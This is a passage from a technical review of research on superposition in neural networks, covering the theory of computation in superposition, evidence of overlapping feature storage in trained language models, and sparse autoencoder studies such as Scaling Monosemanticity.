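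The construction that needs fewer neurons connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of French and baseball, we average all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are on, all of these neurons fire. If only French is on, one of them fires only if its subset also contains a third feature that is on. Hänni and colleagues include each feature in a subset with probability (log d)²/√m, so any two features share about (log d)⁴ neurons, and a given third feature is connected to only a small fraction of those. As long as few features are on, most of the neurons in the average have the correct value for the AND.

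If the inputs are uncompressed, the required width grows only as the eighth power of log d, but this factor is large enough to limit the result's practical use. Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

If the inputs are in superposition, the layer has to read them first, and each neuron adds up the reading errors of all the features in its subset. The paper's abstract gives a width of about d^(2/3) for this case, while its theorem gives about √d, both up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, a million features would take 10,000 neurons by the abstract's figure and 1,000 by the theorem's, compared with 500 billion for the simple method.

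### Keeping errors from building up

Such layers can be chained only if the features stay cleanly readable. Hänni and colleagues show that it isn't enough for a linear boundary to separate the inputs that have a feature from those that don't, because the gap on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily thin. In one of their examples, two features are linearly separable, but no single layer can make their AND linearly separable. A linear probe could therefore detect a concept without error even though the next layer couldn't compute with it.

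Their remedy is an error-correction layer. It reads every feature and writes each active one as a new pattern of +1s and −1s on a random set of roughly √m neurons. It then uses a staircase function built from ReLUs to round each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, which removes any error smaller than a third. The rounding fails if the reading errors add up to more than that, or if three or more active features share a neuron.

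Reading errors limit how many features such a layer can handle. If few features are active, each neuron belongs to the patterns of about d/√m features. Each of these features contributes a reading error of about 1/√m with a random sign, so the total error is about √(d/√m) × 1/√m = √(d/m^1.5). The total error stays small only while d is less than about m^1.5.

A network of width m can emulate a circuit of on/off features whose width is about m^1.5 by alternating AND layers with correction layers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could emulate a circuit with a million features per layer. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs, provided that at most a few features are on at each step.

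This argument is the closest thing to a proof that a projection can compute, but Shi and colleagues note that it is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. It also doesn't cover features that come in degrees. Hänni and colleagues themselves consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

### Why computing takes more width than storing

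Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds for this kind of computation. They consider one architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family, depending on its weights. In one family, each task is to output the d input features in a particular order. There are d! possible orders, and each requires different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(d!) bits. That is about 8500 bits for 1000 features and 18 million bits for a million features.

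The same argument applies to a list of q pairwise ANDs, which takes on the order of q log q bits to specify. A layer of m neurons has about m² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, m must be at least on the order of √(q log q). Equivalently, m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m pairwise ANDs. Allowing the network to make some mistakes doesn't change this.

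Storing features takes fewer neurons than computing them because an activation vector only has to describe one input, while the weights have to contain the connections needed for every input. Specifying which k of d features are active takes about k log d bits. Doubling the width of a layer roughly squares the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold, but only about quadruples the number of ANDs it can compute.

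Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to their bound, with about √q log q neurons. Its answers are exact, so it can be chained without error correction. But the construction assumes that at most two features are active. Allowing k active features makes the network larger by a factor of order k2ᵏ log d, and k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million when k is 20.

The all-pairs construction is consistent with the lower bound, even though it computes d²/2 ANDs with about √d neurons. Computing all the pairs is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. Somebody chooses the pairs later, by picking a readout. But a layer that passes only certain ANDs on to the next layer has to encode that choice in its weights.

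For the same reason, the bound isn't certain to hold for a particular language model, which computes only one function. If the larger model's wiring followed a simple rule, a smaller network might be enough. It seems more likely that the wiring reflects many separate facts about language and the world, in which case the bound is a reasonable guide.

### The limit set by the number of weights

ANDs of on/off features are a narrow kind of computation. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel of Apollo Research (2024) extended the idea to any computation a small network can perform. They pack T small networks, each with n parameters, into one large network. The small networks do unrelated tasks, and only k of them are needed for any one input.

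Each small network receives its own random subspace of the large network's residual stream, the list of values that successive layers read from and add to. Each neuron of a small network has several copies in the large network, and each neuron in the large network serves as a copy for many small networks. If few small networks are active, most copies have the right value, and averaging them gives nearly the right answer. The main source of error is that the subspaces overlap slightly, so a small network picks up traces of the others' values when it reads its own. To keep this error within what the small networks can tolerate, the large network needs on the order of kTn parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

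Suppose the large network has 10,000 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 10,000 values, each small network has 10 of each, and 10 small networks are active at a time. If every small network had its own neurons, 1000 of them would fit. With the construction, about 100,000 fit, ignoring constants and logarithms. Together, these small networks form a larger model with a million neurons per layer, 100 times as many as the network that emulates it. But the larger model has only 20 million weights per layer, compared with 200 million in the network that emulates it, because its neurons connect only within their own small network.

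Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that there is no superposition of parameters. A network can have more features than neurons, but it can't perform more separate operations than it has parameters, since each operation takes some minimum number of bits to specify. They doubt that a better construction could avoid this limit.

The limit implies that a larger model with independent connections must be sparsely connected, as Olah described the upstairs model, so anyone trying to recover its connections from a trained network should expect to find few strong ones per neuron. If the larger model had a million neurons in each layer, connecting every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next would take a trillion weights. An observed network with 100 million weights between those layers can't determine a trillion independent ones. It has about 100 weights for each neuron of the larger model, so each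 of those neurons could have at most about 100 independent connections out of a million possible ones. The connections could be dense only if most of their strengths followed from a much smaller set of numbers.

The construction also allows larger models quite unlike Olah's. The small networks can use any internal format, so their features don't each need a single direction, and features without one would contradict the unit claim. One layer of a small network can also be spread over several layers of the large one, so someone who studied a single layer would find half-finished computations. Bushnaq and Mendel warn that they designed the construction for proofs, that real networks probably work differently, and that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in a way that makes such circuits advantageous.

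### The dispute over compressed computation

These constructions show what weights could do. To see whether training finds such weights, researchers need networks small enough to analyze in detail. One of the first candidates turned out to be misleading. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. The features entered a 1000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions. A residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output, so the neurons only had to compute ReLU(x).

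With one neuron per feature, the network could compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. Ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of 1/6 when that feature is active, so this naive solution has an average loss of 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network did better, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 ReLUs. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation". They suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should, and that it might differ subtly from computation in superposition.

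*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to the residual connection. The 100 random directions aren't exactly perpendicular, so the connection mixes a little of every feature into the outputs of the others. Training the neurons in this network is equivalent to training them alone on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss. A network trained with mixing fell back to the naive loss as soon as training continued without mixing. When the amount of mixing was small, increasing it lowered the loss, which would be odd if the advantage came from computing extra ReLUs.

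This is convincing evidence that the original advantage depended on the mixing, though Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. The mechanism is less clear. Bhagat and colleagues hand-built a solution from M alone that beat the naive loss but didn't match the trained network.

Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of both papers, returned to the problem with Ferreira da Silva in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They removed the residual connection, so the target was ReLU(x) with no mixing. When trained on the squared error, the network still computed half the features and ignored the rest. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more. Suppose the network can either make an error of 1 on half the features and none on the others, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. The first option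 has the lower average squared error (0.5 versus 0.64), so the squared loss favours ignoring half the features. The second has the lower average fourth power (0.41 versus 0.5), so the new loss favours treating all the features alike.

With the new loss, the network handled all 100 features about equally well, and the naive solution's loss was about 28 times the network's. Other exponents, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution. Each feature had large weights on a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto the code neurons of another, the strongest output was the second feature in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from the list of codes and three numbers, with a loss only 13 per cent higher than the original's.

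The codes resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, which makes this the best evidence so far that training can find computation in superposition. But training found it only after the researchers chose a loss that rewards spreading errors evenly, and the outputs were systematically too small. Shi and colleagues report an average slope of 0.81. The absolute-value network, by contrast, learned to share its neurons under ordinary squared error. One likely reason is that its 100 output ReLUs could remove interference, while the later network's outputs were purely linear. Language models are trained with neither loss, so it isn't clear which case is closer to theirs.

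### From possible circuits to the ones models use

Shi and colleagues describe work by Adler and others (2025), who trained two-layer networks on pairwise ANDs. They found signs of a routing scheme from Adler and Shavit's construction, in which inputs go to shared channels assigned to particular outputs. But training doesn't necessarily produce the efficient solutions described in the theory. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the all-pairs AND task, with few neurons but many parameters. That model is far from Adler and Shavit's limits. All these networks are shallow, and researchers chose the features and the task.

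Finding a computed feature in a language model wouldn't show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights lets us read the AND of any two features. To read the AND of "in French" and "about baseball", we add up the activations of the neurons to which both features contribute with the same sign and subtract the activations of the others. The two features reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the difference is large only if both are on. A probe that finds this AND may therefore have found a by-product that no later layer uses.

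Error correction would be a more telling sign. If a model rounds its features back to clean values, small changes to its activations should barely change its output until they pass some threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel (2023) found such plateaus in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which Hänni and colleagues call weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim as evidence that large language models correct errors in specific features. But error correction would also help a model that used superposition only to pass features from layer to layer, so these results don't settle whether models also compute in superposition.

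## What signs of overlapping storage have been measured in trained models?

If language models store features in overlapping directions, researchers should be able to measure signs of the overlap without reconstructing the larger model. They have looked for these signs in single neurons, in how error falls as models get wider, and in how easily small changes to the input cause wrong outputs.

### How many neurons have a simple meaning?

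The largest early count came from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on given texts, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent.

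This is far below the 35 per cent of neurons that a person could quickly explain in the earlier tests by Elhage and colleagues, but both the models and the tests differed. A person who reads only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly may find a clear theme and miss the other texts that activate it more weakly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a small language model. In a search of 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 16 of one neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". The neuron also responds to "prime factors" and to many other unrelated phrases.

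The OpenAI figure is now mainly of historical interest. It also isn't a count of polysemantic neurons, because GPT-4 could have missed a simple meaning, and a neuron could respond to a single concept that is hard to describe briefly.

### Word pairs spread over several neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked more directly at how neurons share features. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use at most k neurons. A probe with k = 1 tests whether any single neuron detects a feature, and probes with larger k show how much a few more neurons help. They trained probes for more than 100 features on seven of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

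Word pairs such as "social security" were a promising place to look for superposition. Such a pair has a meaning that neither word has alone, so a model benefits from detecting it as a unit. Many such pairs are common, and only one can end at any given word, so two pair features are never active at once. For each of 21 pairs, the researchers collected 2000 short passages ending in the pair, 4000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word.

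Many individual neurons in the early layers passed this test almost perfectly, but in ordinary text they also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. A few such neurons can still identify a pair together. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security" and up to 2 for various other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. No single neuron can identify the pair, but their activations sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word combinations they observed. They give similar examples for the other 20 pairs.

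This result also bears on the computation claim, because detecting "social security" requires an AND of two features, "the previous word is *social*" and "the current word is *security*". Here, several polysemantic neurons detect the phrase together. But the researchers chose the neurons and added up their activations themselves, and they did not test whether later layers use the same sum.

The experiment also doesn't show that the layer holds more features than neurons, because the researchers probed for only 21 pairs and each layer of this model has 8192 neurons. They argue that there must be more features than neurons because internet text contains so many distinct things to represent. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has about 5 million neurons and has probably learned the names of more people than that. This is plausible, but it is an estimate of what a model has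 learned, and nobody has matched those names to separate directions in a layer.

Another hint of overlapping storage is that neurons in the first quarter of the layers tended to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases. Toy networks that arranged features in pentagons had a similar combination. Gurnee and colleagues derive this pattern from a calculation that gives every feature its own output neuron, which is impossible in a layer with more features than neurons. They acknowledge that something other than superposition could explain the pattern.

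A feature can take several neurons to detect without being in superposition. For example, a probe for living female footballers might need three monosemantic neurons, one each for living people, women and football. The word-pair neurons are better evidence of superposition because they also responded to text unrelated to the pair.

### What changes in larger models

If polysemantic neurons result from a lack of space, we might expect features to get their own neurons as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but the trend varied by type of feature. Facts about people, such as their occupation, had dedicated neurons only in sufficiently large models. Parts of speech and word pairs were spread over about as many neurons in large models as in small ones.

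Some features also seemed to split into more specific ones in larger models. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and internet comments written in capitals for emphasis. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron was more specialised.

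Even in the smallest model, some broad features seemed to have their own neuron. One neuron responded almost only to French text, and setting it to zero raised the model's loss on French by 8 per cent on average. In the largest model, which has 43 times as many neurons, removing a comparable neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent.

These trends are hard to use as a test of the storage claim. A larger model has more room for features, but it also learns rarer features that take up that room, so its neurons could become more or less specialised depending on which effect is stronger.

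### How loss falls with width

Interference should also affect a model's overall error. In a layer with m dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√m, so their squared overlap is typically about 1/m. If most of the error comes from interference, doubling the width should therefore halve the error.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this with a version of the toy model of storage that had 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They controlled how much the features overlapped with weight decay, the penalty on large weights. With strong weight decay, the networks stored roughly as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the rarer ones, so their loss depended on how common the dropped features were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, then the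 total frequency of all the features after the first m, and therefore the loss, is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1).

When the researchers reversed the penalty, so that training pushed every feature direction towards length one, the networks stored all the features, with overlaps between them. The loss then fell roughly as 1/m regardless of how the frequencies were distributed. For three very different distributions, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89.

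Liu and colleagues then looked for the same relationship in four families of open language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They treated each token as a feature. A model's output layer has one direction for each token and scores the token by taking the dot product of that direction with the final activation vector. The vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, but the smaller models are at most a few thousand dimensions wide, so the directions have to overlap. The mean squared overlap fell roughly in inverse proportion to model width, although the researchers considered the data too noisy to fit a line.

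For the loss, they fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on width and can differ between model families and test datasets. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would then remove 47 per cent of the width-dependent loss, compared with the predicted 50 per cent. For the Chinchilla models, from a well-known study of how loss depends on model size, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

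The agreement is close, but it is weak evidence for the storage claim. Wider models usually have more layers too, and in the Chinchilla models the number of parameters grows roughly as width to the power 2.52. Liu and colleagues obtained the Chinchilla exponent for width by multiplying 2.52 by 0.35, the known exponent relating loss to the number of parameters. Any theory that explained the 0.35 would therefore explain the result just as well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss comes from the processing in a model's layers, and expect this part to fall at a similar rate as models grow.

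A model without superposition could also produce an exponent of 0.91 if its feature frequencies had α = 1.91. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, which makes this explanation unlikely if tokens are the features. But the projection hypothesis is about concepts such as "in French" or "about baseball", and we don't know how their frequencies are distributed.

The overlaps themselves were measured only in the output layer, where they are unavoidable because there are more tokens than dimensions. Even random directions in m dimensions would have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The measurement therefore confirms that a language model can work with overlapping output directions, but we can't infer from it what the hidden layers store.

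### Attacks that exploit interference

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a model fail. Such changes could exploit interference by simultaneously activating many features that rarely occur together in ordinary inputs. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to adversarial examples rose more than threefold, closely tracking the number of features per dimension.

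We can see why from the overlaps. Suppose that an attacker may change the feature values by a vector of total length 1 and wants to change the readout of feature i as much as possible. If we ignore the ReLU, the largest possible change is

√(Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²)

where the sum includes feature i itself. If all directions have length one and are perpendicular, this is 1. If 400 other features each have an overlap of 0.1 with feature i, it is √(1 + 400 × 0.01), or about 2.2. The sum under the square root is also the reciprocal of Dᵢ, the fraction of a dimension that feature i receives. Features that share their dimensions with many others are therefore easier to attack.

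Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the toy experiment with a stronger attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed antipodal pairs, possibly because the ReLU removes the negative interference within each pair. Networks they trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than networks trained on ordinary inputs with the same sparsity. Some were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

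A more specific prediction is that the overlaps between features determine which input changes best fool a model. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small linear networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. The networks had fewer dimensions than classes. To move an input from class j to class k, the best attack changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ), where wᵢ is the direction for class i. This would change only the evidence for j and k if all the class directions were perpendicular, but when they overlap, it also changes the evidence for other classes.

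Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted attacks for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes had a similarity of about zero. The close match is partly to be expected, because the search follows the gradient of the loss, which in a linear network already points largely in the predicted direction. The results on transfer are more informative. An attack designed for one network fooled another in as few as 5 per cent of cases when their class directions were arranged differently, but in up to 98 per cent when the arrangements were similar.

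Stevinson and colleagues also report that attacks on image classifiers had the predicted structure. They had inserted a narrow layer before the output in most of these networks to force the classes to overlap. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy. The error was lower for the more robust versions, which they interpret as less superposition. But attack-resistant training might also simplify activations in other ways, such as by confining them to fewer dimensions, which could lower the error without reducing the overlap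 between features.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska et al., 2025) estimated the number of features from sparse autoencoder activations and found that training networks to resist attacks sometimes increased it. Networks with ample capacity for a simple task gained features as they became more robust, while those with a hard task or little capacity lost them. This contradicts the simple version of the prediction, that more superposition always means more vulnerability. Both studies depend on sparse autoencoders, and neither is about language models.

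### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

Polysemantic neurons would also appear if a layer had enough dimensions for all its features but their directions were rotated away from the neuron axes, as in the earlier two-neuron example. We should expect this in the residual stream because no activation function acts on its coordinates, so polysemantic coordinates there are not evidence of superposition. In a layer of neurons, the activation function tends to align features with the axes, but the layer could still spread perpendicular features over several neurons.

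To test whether the neuron axes are special, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 neurons in a layer that best detected a word pair with the 50 best directions in a randomly chosen set of axes. The neurons detected the pairs better, which makes an arbitrary rotation unlikely in the early layers they tested. This result doesn't rule out a rotation that spreads each feature over just a few neurons.

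Neurons could also become polysemantic by chance, as they did in Lecomte and colleagues' small networks, which had enough neurons to give each feature its own. If each of 1000 features settled at random on one of 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features would share a neuron, even though the layer would be ten times as wide as necessary. Features that share a neuron by chance also interfere with each other, so finding interference doesn't rule out chance. But if chance were the main cause, a model with one neuron per feature would need no more neurons than the observed model, so the observed model wouldn't be a compressed version of a larger one.

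A third objection is that individual neurons may not be meaningful units. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) found that the images that most strongly activated a random direction in an image classifier looked as coherent as those for a single neuron. One possible reason is that similar images have similar activation vectors, so the most extreme examples in any direction tend to resemble one another. Themes in a neuron's top examples are therefore poor evidence of whether the network uses that neuron for one concept or several. The finding doesn't count against superposition, since a random direction in a layer with superposition would also overlap with many features and could respond most strongly to a few of them. The word-pair comparison is more reliable here because it used labelled examples instead of a visual impression.

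The table compares what the first two explanations predict with the main findings.

| Finding | Expected from rotated features that don't overlap? | Expected from chance sharing with spare neurons? |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons respond to unrelated things | Yes | Yes |
| Neurons detect word pairs better than random directions (Gurnee and colleagues) | Not if the rotation is arbitrary | Yes |
| Several polysemantic neurons together identify "social security" (Gurnee and colleagues) | Yes | Not if each feature settles on one neuron |
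| Output layers have more token directions than dimensions (Liu and colleagues) | No | No |
| Attacks change the evidence for unrelated classes (Stevinson and colleagues) | No | Yes, if the classes share neurons |

Only the output-layer finding rules out both alternatives, and it concerns tokens, whose number the model's designers chose. For the hidden layers of language models, the word pairs are the best evidence here. They make an arbitrary rotation unlikely and don't fit the simplest form of chance sharing, but a more limited rotation could still explain them. To rule that out, researchers would have to identify more separate features in a hidden layer than it has dimensions, and 21 word pairs in 8192 neurons are far fewer than that.

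## Do single-concept units appear when the larger model's neurons are reconstructed?

Testing for features one at a time, as Gurnee and colleagues did with word pairs, is slow when a layer may have more features than dimensions, and it finds only features that somebody thought to look for. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to try to recover all of a layer's features at once, without listing them in advance. If this works, the SAE's units, called *latents*, correspond to the larger model's neurons.

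### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run a trained model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activation vector h for each token. They then train a separate, much wider network to rebuild these vectors, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The first half of this network, the encoder, computes the value of each latent from h:

f = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

Each row of the matrix E is the direction along which one latent reads h, and b and c are biases. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per latent:

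ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ has length one, and the set of all these directions is the *dictionary*. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the latents, which pushes training towards solutions with few active latents, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some newer designs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the k largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero.

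The decoder has the same form as the projection h = Wx. Its directions estimate the columns of W, and the latents estimate the values in x, so each latent is a candidate neuron of the larger model.

The example of French, baseball and code shows how the penalty can lead the autoencoder to the right directions. Suppose that only one concept is active at a time, at full strength. A dictionary with the three directions of the triangle rebuilds every vector perfectly with a single latent of strength 1. A dictionary with the positive and negative directions of each of the two neurons also rebuilds every vector perfectly, but it needs two latents with a total strength of 1.37 to rebuild French, which is at (0.5, 0.87). The penalty therefore favours the triangle, even though the autoencoder is given no labels for the concepts.

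The same penalty can produce latents that are not neurons of the larger model. French and code together give the vector (1, 0). Rebuilding it with separate latents for the two concepts takes a total strength of 2, while a single latent for the combination takes 1. If the two concepts often occur together and the dictionary has room, training will tend to add a "French and code" latent. The penalty also makes strengths too low. With one active feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so λ = 0.2 gives a strength of 0.9.

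In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) deliberately chose a sparse autoencoder over stronger methods for finding a dictionary because they were concerned that a stronger method could recover features that the model itself can't access. A sparse autoencoder computes each latent with just one weighted sum and a ReLU, like a neuron in the next layer.

### What the method takes for granted

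Researchers often cite sparse autoencoders as evidence for the projection hypothesis, but much of the hypothesis is built into the method. The decoder can only add up fixed directions, each with one strength, so it describes every layer in the terms of the unit claim. The penalty makes that description sparse. Researchers also choose the number of latents, so they can't count it as a discovery when the dictionary has more directions than the layer has dimensions.

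Reconstruction would also be expected to improve as the dictionary grows, even if the data had no concepts behind it. For example, if points are spread evenly around a circle and each is reconstructed from one active latent, four evenly spaced directions lose half the squared length of the worst-placed points. Eight evenly spaced directions lose 15 per cent, and sixteen lose 4 per cent.

But the loss contains no term for whether a person can understand a latent, and it ignores what the rest of the model does with the activations. The method can therefore provide evidence in two ways: if people can understand the latents, and if changing a latent changes the model's output in the way its apparent meaning suggests. The training objective doesn't reward either result.

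### A layer with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors, and analysed one with 4096 latents most closely. Of these latents, 168 never activated in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated less than once in a million tokens. That leaves 3636 latents, about seven times the number of neurons.

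One of these latents responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the latent. The share is 98 per cent for strong activations and 25 per cent for the weakest. No single neuron matches the latent. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and at least 27 neurons contribute sizeably to the latent's direction. Removing the latent's contribution from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

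The Arabic latent was chosen because it is easy to check. To assess more typical latents, one of the paper's authors rated a random selection of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. For each, he saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The ratings covered how consistent the examples were and whether the latent or neuron raised the probability of fitting next tokens. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't guess at a meaning and anything above 8 was quite interpretable.

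This difference is large, but it is based on one person's judgement of 162 latents and neurons. Latents also did better in an automated test, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron, then had to identify which tokens that latent or neuron made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

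Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had reported a similar advantage shortly before in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The latents they found in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model scored higher on automated interpretability than the other directions they tried, especially in the early layers.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the latents were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live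 latents.

Some latents respond to the same concept in very different forms. One responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Another activates on many kinds of programming error, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, but not on misspelt words in English prose. Latents were again easier to interpret than neurons. For 82 per cent of the latents sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent's activity.

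Templeton and colleagues also set latents to artificial values while the model was running, which they call *steering*. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting the programming-error latent to three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code. They found another latent for functions that add numbers. When they raised it while the model worked through a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

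In each case they had interpreted the latent from the texts that activate it, and then tested it on a text that didn't activate it. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions roughly as the interpretations suggest. But a direction that mixes several related concepts could have much the same effect, so this isn't evidence that a direction is one indivisible unit. Values of three to ten times the maximum are also far outside the model's normal range.

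### What the reconstructions leave out

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how common it was. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had an even chance of having a latent if its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which is a little less than once in 12 million tokens for a dictionary with 12 million live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

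A reconstruction can still contain the information for a concept that has no latent of its own, since several broader latents can identify the concept together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would be enough to identify New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They estimated that finding them all, across all layers, would take much more computing power than was used to train the model.

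We can also measure what the reconstruction misses without naming any concepts. The explained variance is one minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to 35 per cent was left over. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reported 85 and 89 per cent for two layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 were active on each token. These figures can't show how much the method has improved, because the models and the dictionaries both differ.

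Researchers call the part of the activations that autoencoders fail to reconstruct *dark matter*. Gurnee reported in a 2024 post that replacing activations with their reconstructions changed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did. Some of the dark matter therefore seems to be information the model uses rather than random noise.

A more relevant measure is how much worse the model predicts text when its activations are replaced by the reconstructions. Researchers usually compare this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. The dictionary of 4096 latents in the 512-neuron layer recovered 79 per cent of the loss added by zeroing, and the one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5 per cent.

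Such percentages look high because they compare the reconstructions with a very low standard, a model with a deleted layer. Suppose that deleting a layer raises the loss from 2.0 to 6.0 and using reconstructions raises it to only 2.2. The reconstructions have then recovered 95 per cent of the increase. But loss falls slowly as developers use more compute, and getting from 2.2 to 2.0 might have taken most of the compute used in training. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore measured the damage by how much compute it would take to train an equally good model. With reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents in one layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent as much compute.

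This gap is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat a dictionary as the larger model. The latents may capture most of what the layer represents, but they miss much of what made GPT-4 better than a model trained with far less compute.

### The same scores from random networks

If latents with clear meanings are evidence about what a model has learned, they should be rare in a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and training a new autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "file". The others activated on seemingly arbitrary text, and the researchers couldn't find convincing interpretations for them.

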